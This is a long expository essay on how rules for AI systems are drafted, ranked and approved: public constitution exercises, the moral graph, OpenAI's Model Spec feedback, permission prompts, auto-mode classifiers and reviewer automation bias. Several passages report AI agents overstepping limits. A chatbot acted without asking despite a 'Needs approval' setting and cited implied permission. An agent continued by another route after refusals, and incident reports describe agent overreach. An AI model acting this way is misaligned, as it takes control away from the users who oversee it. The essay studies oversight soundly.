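In a *strict order*, the top rule decides and the lower ones only break ties. Reply X wins because 0.9 beats 0.8, even though it is rude and rambling. With *weights*, the system multiplies each score by the rule's weight and adds up the results. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give

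$$X: 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.55 \qquad Y: 0.40 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.85$$

so reply Y wins easily. Reply X would win only if the first rule had more than 87.5% of the total weight.

Both methods follow the manager's ranking, so a manager who doesn't know which one the system uses hasn't settled what the chatbot will do. Weights also require numbers that a ranking doesn't contain, and the developer may end up choosing them. A strict order needs none, but under it a small grading error can change which reply wins. If the grader had scored reply X 0.11 lower on the first rule, reply Y would have won.

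A *partial order* leaves some pairs of rules unranked. The manager might say only that exactness and kindness both matter more than brevity. Reply X is better on one of those two rules and reply Y on the other, so the ranking allows either reply.

### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, worked out a formal version of this idea at nuTonomy, a company that developed self-driving cars. Each rule gives a path a violation score, which is zero if the car complies and rises with the seriousness of the violation. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with an order that can be partial. Path $x$ is at least as good as path $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates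 more, $x$ does better on some higher-ranked rule:

$$x \precsim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' \text{ above } r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In one example, an obstacle stands in the car's lane, and the car can take four paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
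| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rule against being blocked comes first and the rule favouring short paths comes last. Staying in the lane and keeping a safe distance are in between, and neither ranks above the other. This rulebook ranks path a last and puts c ahead of d because c is shorter, but it doesn't rank b against c. If lane-keeping ranks higher, the car squeezes past on path b, and if distance ranks higher, it crosses the line on path c. nuTonomy's planning software planned these two manoeuvres when Censi and colleagues gave it each order in turn.

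The car still has to choose a path, so developers rank the remaining pairs to complete the order. A partial order is useful because it shows which priorities the public or a regulator set and which the developer filled in.

Adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook can only break ties, but adding one anywhere else can reverse existing preferences. If the shop put the kettle rule at the top of its list, that rule could override rules the manager had approved months earlier.

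NuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, in about a dozen ranked groups. They considered every priority open to discussion except human safety, which comes first. They thought the important questions of safety and liability should be settled by regulations that follow an informed public debate, not by engineers.

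### Rules that the public wrote

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, members of the public wrote the rules themselves. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region and had at least heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant.

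The researchers didn't simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one almost twice as large as the other, and gave each statement a score for *group-aware consensus*:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The score for statement $s$ is the product of the estimated shares of the two groups that agree with it. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one scores 0.45, and a statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included, although about three quarters of all participants support the first.

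This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process involves a kind of majority rule. A minority that the software recognises as a group can block a statement, but a smaller or more scattered minority can't. Huang and colleagues also chose the cut-off partly for convenience, so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. If the software had found three groups, a statement with 86% support in each would have scored 0.64 and missed the same cut-off.

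The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They merged statements because Constitutional AI draws its principles at random, so an idea that appears in several principles influences more of the training. The constitution did not otherwise rank its principles, and Huang and colleagues left conflicts between them to the model.

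They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, especially disability. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and human raters found them about equally helpful.

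On political questions, the public's model matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, which would fit the participants' wish for impartiality. Testing whether a model shares the public's opinions can therefore mislead about whether it follows the public's rules.

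### Values cards and the moral graph

Statements that nearly everyone supports can be too vague to guide a model. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, give an example from the public's constitution: "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." They tried to get more specific answers by asking people what they pay attention to when they make a choice.

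The 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three difficult messages to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In another, a parent asked how to handle a son who refused to do his homework. In the third, a user asked for a description of the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

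GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider and drafted a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. For the abortion question, one approach was to help the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another was to help her find more experienced people in her life. Participants could correct their card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with one.

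Next, participants compared other people's values. GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone moved from one value to another in a particular situation. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most people said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. After merging duplicates, they had a *moral graph* of 85 values and 100 arrows.

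The researchers ranked the values for each situation with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. A value scores well if arrows lead to it from many other values, especially high-scoring ones. If some people find A wiser than B, and others find D wiser than A, both judgements raise D's score.

Participants liked the process. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's position in the graph was fair. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. Participants also rated the process more highly than a similar sample rated a repeat of the Polis exercise.

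Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped the method would let relevant experience count without anyone having to choose the experts. Among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, it rose towards the top when ranked by PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is one value on one question, and it came up in only 22% of 60 conversations with these people.

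The most serious weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. People may have been approving a persuasive story more than a value, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how easily a story can sway people. They could have tested this by having GPT-4 also write a story in which the person moved in the opposite direction. If most readers approved of both, the arrows would be little evidence that people consider one value wiser than another.

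Most pairs of values in the graph also have no arrow between them. The 85 values make 3,570 pairs, and 100 arrows can cover at most 2.8% of them. PageRank still gives every value a score, so it can order two values that nobody has compared.

### From ranked replies to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, which had funded the moral graph study, later ran an exercise in which the public judged replies instead of reviewing the rules in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the US, and that all of them could read English. Each person received between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree, ranked four replies to each, and explained the ranking. Models had written all four replies, three of which were meant to represent different opinions.

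OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the document. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% doesn't necessarily show that people agree with the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that it had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably affected how the model read the Spec. The same model might have agreed with people at least as often without the Spec, as GPT-4o did without the constitutions that Findeis and colleagues derived. A second run without the Spec could have checked this.

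OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into rules:

- In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranking model then applied each change, and OpenAI selected the ones that brought its rankings closer to people's.
- In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

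The automated version can handle far more responses, but the researcher was better at subtle cases. In one conversation, the researcher noticed indirect suicidal intent that the automated version missed. The automated version also used the same ranking model to find the disagreements and to test the solutions, so if that model misinterpreted a rule, the test might not have revealed it.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, considering safety policy, product plans and risks that the participants hadn't been asked about. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, lists some of the decisions. OpenAI adopted a clarification that political content for a broad audience is allowed regardless of the politician, party or campaign it concerns. Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused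 because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow it before the exercise, but put it off until it had better safeguards. In October 2025 the company said that it would allow erotic content (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Given its earlier intention, the announcement isn't good evidence that the public changed the company's mind.

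The public's role was therefore advisory, and OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that collective exercises of this kind can fall short of democratic legitimacy. OpenAI raises a similar concern about its own process, because people may find the automated steps hard to interpret.

### Cycles and the choice of options

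Even if a company wanted to do exactly what the public preferred, the public might not have a consistent ranking. Suppose three customers rank the shop's rules like this:

| Customer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | Kind | Brief |
| 2 | Kind | Brief | Exact |
| 3 | Brief | Exact | Kind |

Two of the three customers put exactness above kindness, two put kindness above brevity, and two put brevity above exactness. Each customer's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no strict order agrees with all three majority preferences. If three people ranked three rules at random, this would happen in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%.

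In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the shop first votes on exactness against kindness, exactness wins but then loses to brevity, so brevity is the final winner. Exactness is the final winner if the shop starts with kindness against brevity, because kindness wins that vote and then loses to exactness.

The arrows in the moral graph come from majority votes, so they can form cycles too. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle and ignored its arrows. Few cycles could form in a graph with so few arrows, so this is weak evidence that people's values fit together well. For conflicts that no shared value can resolve, the researchers suggest giving people separate personalised models or using another method, such as voting.

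Giving each option a number avoids cycles, because numbers always have an order. But the winner can depend on which other options are listed. Suppose three people rank three replies X, Y, Z and two people rank them Y, Z, X. The average position of X is 1.8 and that of Y is 1.6, so Y wins. Without Z, the averages are 1.4 for X and 1.6 for Y, so X wins. Adding Z changes the winner even though everyone prefers Y to Z.

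The people who prepare a vote therefore have some control over its result. Huang and colleagues started their exercise with 21 statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They think this made little difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see those statements. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because the chatbot couldn't report anything. That was reasonable for the chatbot they were training, but voters would have a real choice to make about an agent that can send email.

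In OpenAI's exercise, participants could rank only the replies that models had written. If all four replies to a prompt gave advice, the ranking couldn't show that people would have preferred the chatbot to ask a question first.

### Whether the rules produce the behaviour people wanted

People can agree on a rule, or feel that a process represented them, without liking how a model behaves when it follows the result. The three exercises measured different things, and none directly tested whether people liked that behaviour.

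| Exercise | Who worded the rules | What it measured | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, then researchers | Votes on statements, and a trained model's bias, knowledge and helpfulness | Whether the model followed each principle |
| Moral graph | GPT-4, with participants' corrections | Whether people felt represented and found the graph fair | How a model trained on the graph would behave |
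| Collective alignment | Models and a researcher | Agreement between people's rankings and a model's reading of the Spec | Whether participants would approve the new wording or the replies it led to |

Huang and colleagues found some differences in behaviour that fit the wording of the constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the other model refused to answer. But the researchers had written some of their prompts to bring out such differences. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle.

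In *CoVal*, a follow-up to OpenAI's exercise, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing behaviour. While ranking replies, participants had also rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt, from −10 (avoid) to 10 (do), and could add their own. The researchers turned the criteria and ratings into rubrics and tested them on new replies to 140 of the prompts. The 982 people in this test, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before, preferred the reply with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rubrics put about 75% of the pairs of replies in the same order as the group's average ranking for each prompt.

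The criteria partly predict which replies people like, but they predict a group's ranking much better than one person's choice. People also disagreed with one another, so no single rubric could have matched them all. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria may also have anchored people's answers.

The rubrics came in two versions. The full version weighted each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it, so an average of 5 from 16 people counted as much as a 10 from one person. The shorter version kept at most four criteria per prompt and weighted them equally. The two versions put about 90% of pairs in the same order, so the choice of weights seems to have mattered much less here than for replies X and Y.

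However, the shorter rubric removed some disagreements without settling them. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and others wanted it to include the Islamic context. The shorter rubric contained neither criterion, so a model could do either and get the same score.

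A more direct test would ask people to compare replies from before and after the chosen rules were applied, without telling them which were which. Klingefjord and colleagues didn't yet know whether users would prefer a model trained on their graph. *Most people would prefer a compliant assistant, but a cofounder with integrity* describes a small model trained on conversations that discuss values explicitly. Early user studies suggested that people liked it and could recognise its values, but it is still unclear how to measure this reliably at scale.

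## What records of AI agents show about approval

Some AI agents run commands, send messages and spend money through a person's computer or accounts. Many ask for permission before a risky step. They ask so often that companies can count far more answers than the studies of drafted rules collected.

*Runtime approval* is a person's yes or no to a single action while an agent is working. Carelessly approving a rule can do more damage, because the rule covers actions that haven't come up yet.

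### How one click becomes a rule

Some agents let users approve an action and a rule in one answer. When Claude Code is about to run a project's tests with the command `npm test`, the user can answer "Yes", "No" or "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any further text. According to Anthropic, the software saves the third answer as a rule and applies it to future sessions throughout the same project. Giving this answer to several commands chained together can save up to five rules at once.

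When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval during a task, it may also draft a rule and propose it to the user. OpenAI's documentation page *Rules* tells users to review the proposed rule carefully. A rule can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, which the software checks when it loads the rule. These examples are optional, but they could help a reviewer see the rule's scope.

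The shop's agent could work the same way. If it asks to refund the cracked kettle and the manager picks "Yes, and don't ask again about damaged items", the manager has approved the kettle rule after looking at one refund.

### An experiment with rules set in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether rules set in advance protect people better than runtime approval. The 113 participants lived in the US and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For instance, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read private messages.

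The experiment compared three designs:

- In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- In the second, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10, including all the overreach, to the 44 people in the group.
- In the third, 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. They could choose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

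| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Requests for overreaching actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the first group and about 15 points less than the second. Only the difference from the first group was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

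The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the user. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreaching actions. Their rules blocked 31, let 15 run and sent 199 back to the participants, who explicitly approved 133. In all, 148 overreaching actions ran.

That last figure sounds worse than it is, since users in the other two groups had approved every overreaching action that ran. It is less clear why people with rules approved two thirds of the requests they saw. Selection may be part of the reason, because anyone who chose "never" didn't see those requests, so more permissive people answered them. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if we count all 46 actions that the rules decided as refusals, people approved 133 of 245, or 54%, still a higher share than in either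 of the other groups. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risks, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

Some of the overreach was probably welcome. All 31 people with rules who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, as did 88% of the first group. Excluding that action, the approval rates are still 61% with rules, 32% in the first group and 40% in the second. People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they felt about examples of such actions. In 56 cases, someone with an "ask me first" rule was asked to approve an action they had said should never happen, and they approved 24 of those requests.

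The groups were not perfectly comparable. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the group with rules when only that group was still open. Among the first 94 participants, the differences were slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points, but only 16 of them were in the group with rules. An equal random split would rarely produce such a small group, so more people may have dropped out of it. The simulation also involved no real money or private data.

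### What this means for drafted rules

People set these rules themselves, by choosing among three options for broad categories. When they could have settled a question in advance, they usually put it off. Because they weren't reviewing rules that a model had drafted, the experiment doesn't show whether they would notice a fault in one.

A model could make the rule easier to settle by drafting a narrower version, such as "Pay for rides I have asked for, but never buy extras", so that the user only has to agree. But a faulty draft could do more damage than "ask me first", because if it allows too much, the model won't ask before making a payment the user might have refused.

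A model might also not know which rule to draft. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the assigned tasks. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", which is understandable because they didn't know what the assistant would try to do, and the drafting model might not know either. In the other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

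Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a rule for the user to confirm. For example, someone who keeps allowing messages to the same colleague might be offered a rule that covers only that colleague. *Hedwig* (2026) demonstrates a similar system for coding. The system uses a developer's decisions to learn when to ask for approval, and it shows the developer its interpretation of each rule before saving it.

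Past approvals may be a poor guide to what people want. A system that learned from the 133 approvals in Yan's experiment could have proposed rules that allowed more overreach. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and advise against treating it as a stable preference.

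The software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. In the experiment, Yan set the categories by hand. In a separate test, a model assigned tools to categories from their descriptions, and Yan simulated "never" rules based on its answers. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A user could therefore approve the right rule and still not be protected from some of the actions it is meant to stop.

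### How often people approve Claude Code's requests

The best-known approval figures come from two Anthropic articles about *auto mode*, in which a model called a classifier approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic was justifying a product change both times, and a high approval rate helped its case. It doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the rise may not mean that users became less careful.

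Anthropic attributes the high rates partly to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention after approving many requests. It also acknowledges that most requests are probably safe. An approval rate alone can't separate the two explanations, because even a careful reviewer will approve nearly all requests if nearly all are safe. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a similar reviewing model at OpenAI approves about 99% of the real requests it reviews, yet it rejected 90% of the artificial test cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions.

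### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic also reports a test in which a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The command never ran, even if a tester approved it. The researchers gave the same commands to the classifier.

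| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic gives the totals for blocked commands and the two counts of disagreements, and the other numbers are calculated from these. The testers' hit rate was 13.6%, and the classifier's was 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone, so a second reviewer who barely reads the commands adds little.

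Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This is strong evidence of some kind of fatigue, but without knowing how often testers blocked safe commands, we can't tell whether they got worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones or just became more willing to approve.

The test gives no false alarm rate for the classifier either, but Anthropic's earlier article gives one for the March version. Among 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, that version wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

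The test may still exaggerate the classifier's advantage. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where their own files weren't at risk, and the commands were clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic had also tried the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent went too far, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

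In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user's approval covered the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users who choose different modes may also do different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Even if people actually catch dangerous commands at twice the rate found in the test, they would miss nearly three quarters of them.

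### Who reads the requests

Developers' own accounts are consistent with these records. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring". However, 77% said they checked more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges.

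Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make people more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents. Warning reviewers that drafted rules can be faulty may therefore not be enough to make them review the rules closely.

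*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, in some cases because users had turned off approval requests. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files, so even a careful reader might have lacked the information needed to judge it. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the file `setup.py`. The reports don't show how often approval goes wrong, because people write them only when something has gone wrong.

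Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a summary of an Anthropic study, reports that experienced users relied more on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, so more automatic approval doesn't always mean less attention. After people approve a rule for a customer chatbot, they can catch problems this way only if somebody watches the conversations.

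### Broad rules that stop the requests

Many people deal with the interruptions by writing a much broader rule than they need. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed some commands to run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which permits almost anything. It's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, but either way, at least about a quarter of all users had a rule that permits nearly everything.

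Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. Like the kettle rule, this one looks specific, but a user who approves it with one harmless script in mind also allows a script that deletes their files.

When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code sets these broad rules aside and has the classifier check the commands. Anthropic evidently doesn't think that having such a rule means the user has considered everything it covers.

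### Plans compared with single requests

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

There are several possible reasons. A plan describes a whole approach, so it can differ from what the user wants in more ways than a single command can. A plan also comes before the work begins, whereas a permission request interrupts the work. Rejecting a plan rules out an approach, while denying a request may block only one step. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the earlier refusals.

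A high rejection rate doesn't show that people reject the right plans. In the experiment with everyday plans drafted by GPT-3.5, people distrusted faulty and sound plans equally often. Some of the 39% may have been good plans that the user wanted to adjust.

A drafted rule resembles both a plan and a permission request. Like a plan, it says in ordinary language what should happen in future, and the reviewer often has time to think about it. People probably read the three procedures a week that Zendesk's software drafts in this way. But a rule can also be a single routine-looking line, and Codex may propose one while the user is waiting for a task to finish. How carefully people review a draft probably depends more on the setting than on whether the text is called a rule. The shop's manager might read the first of 40 drafts like a plan and the last like a permission request.

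Companies could learn more from records they may already keep, and could report how often users accept, edit or reject a proposed rule, how long they take to decide, and how often they later remove it. If, for example, people accepted 97% of the rules proposed inside permission requests but only 60% of those in a weekly list, the setting would probably be affecting how they read the rules. These rates wouldn't show which group was better at finding faults.

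A proper test would give reviewers the same faulty and sound rules in each setting and compare how often they caught the faulty ones and how often they wrongly flagged the sound ones. If they caught 14% of faulty rules in one setting and 39% in the other, about 50 faulty rules per setting would usually be enough to reveal the difference, though more would be needed if each person judged several. In any setting, people who review rules have less chance to learn from their mistakes than people who review plans, because a bad rule may cause no complaint. A bad plan usually causes trouble within hours, so users learn to read plans more carefully.

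### Changing or withdrawing a rule

A careless approval does less harm if the user can easily take it back. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Another two update their rules based on choices the user makes while the agent is running, but give the user no way to prevent or undo the update. In such a system, a hasty approval could become a permanent rule that the user never saw.

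Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These were generally better at letting users change permissions, but when the researchers gave Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, access to a folder, they found no way to revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones still had it when reopened. The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking even when the setting was "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft and explained that the user's request had implied permission.

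Claude Code lists every saved permission rule and lets the user remove one while the agent is working. But removing a rule doesn't always end what it allowed. In *AC4A* (2026), a model turns a plain-language request into a formal permission for the user to review. Two permissions can cover the same access, so if the user removes one, the other may still allow it. The shop would have the same problem if the manager deleted the kettle rule but an older rule said "Refund any customer who is unhappy with an item."

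Someone has to notice that a rule is causing trouble before anyone can withdraw it. But a rule that ends an agent's requests for approval also removes the user's chances to see what the agent is doing through those requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of respondents wanted a lasting record of agents' activity, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited agents' actions. For the shop, a monthly list of refunds paid under the kettle rule might be enough, if it gave the reason for each refund and the date of purchase.

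## Experiments on making reviewers more careful

Checking last month's refunds reveals a bad rule only after it has cost the shop money. Catching the rule during review would prevent that loss, and researchers have tried several ways to make reviewers more careful. Most of these methods aim to reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

### When people trust a machine too much

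In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the early research on automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they traced the bias to limited attention. People skip their own checks most often when they have a lot else to think about.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. An *error of commission* is following bad advice, and an *error of omission* is missing a problem that the machine didn't point out. The shop's manager makes an error of commission by approving the kettle rule, and an error of omission by forgetting about presents because no draft mentions them.

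Some people are more prone to automation bias than others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine had paid online workers judging things they had no stake in. This is encouraging for a manager who knows the shop, but the education experts in *EduPanel* still missed more than half of the planted errors.

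Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers made up the figures but told participants they came from an AI. People caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Judging a drafted rule is probably more like catching this last kind of error than spotting a misspelt number.

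A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it was only 75 pence. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. They also objected more often to correct figures, but were more accurate overall.

In one experiment, people who had to type in the right figure after marking one as wrong marked fewer as wrong. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy didn't fall. An organization whose review form requires new wording for every rejected rule should expect fewer rejections.

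Nobody seems to have tested the four remedies below on rules that a model drafted for an AI system. The evidence comes from tests on meals, essays, summaries, labels and plans, so its relevance to drafted rules is partly a guess. At least one small controlled test, on instructions for a chatbot, had people judge cases instead of rule text.

### Deciding first, pausing and giving reasons

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can continue. In a 2021 experiment that later studies built on, 199 people looked at photos of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after choosing for themselves, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking to see it.

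When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient only 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 27% of the time with one of the forcing steps. But people who had no AI got 49% right on the same meals, so the forcing steps undid less than half of the damage. The steps didn't reduce accuracy across all the meals, but people found the system more complex with them. None of the three steps worked significantly better than the others.

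The shop's manager can't decide whether to approve a rule before seeing it, but could write down what should happen in a few cases, or draft their own rule, before opening the model's version.

Another option is to make reviewers give reasons. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this with students who had written short research proposals. The researchers had GPT-4.1 make eight suggestions for each proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited invented references, and another recommended irrelevant data. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

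| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$), calculated from these averages | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Median time, excluding students who accepted everything | 2.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

The students who gave reasons got better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, rather than rejecting more of both. At these rates, reviewers would approve 2.5 of the shop's 6 faulty rules instead of 3.9. If each rule took as long as one suggestion, writing reasons for 40 rules would add about 15 minutes, which seems worthwhile.

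Students often gave superficial reasons for their decisions. They accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed one as "Not really necessary". Rejecting the flawed suggestions was right, but a manager who doesn't know what is wrong with a rule can't repair it.

Asking for a separate decision on each suggestion may not be enough by itself to make reviewers more careful. Of the students who made separate decisions without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of a third group that had an "accept all" option.

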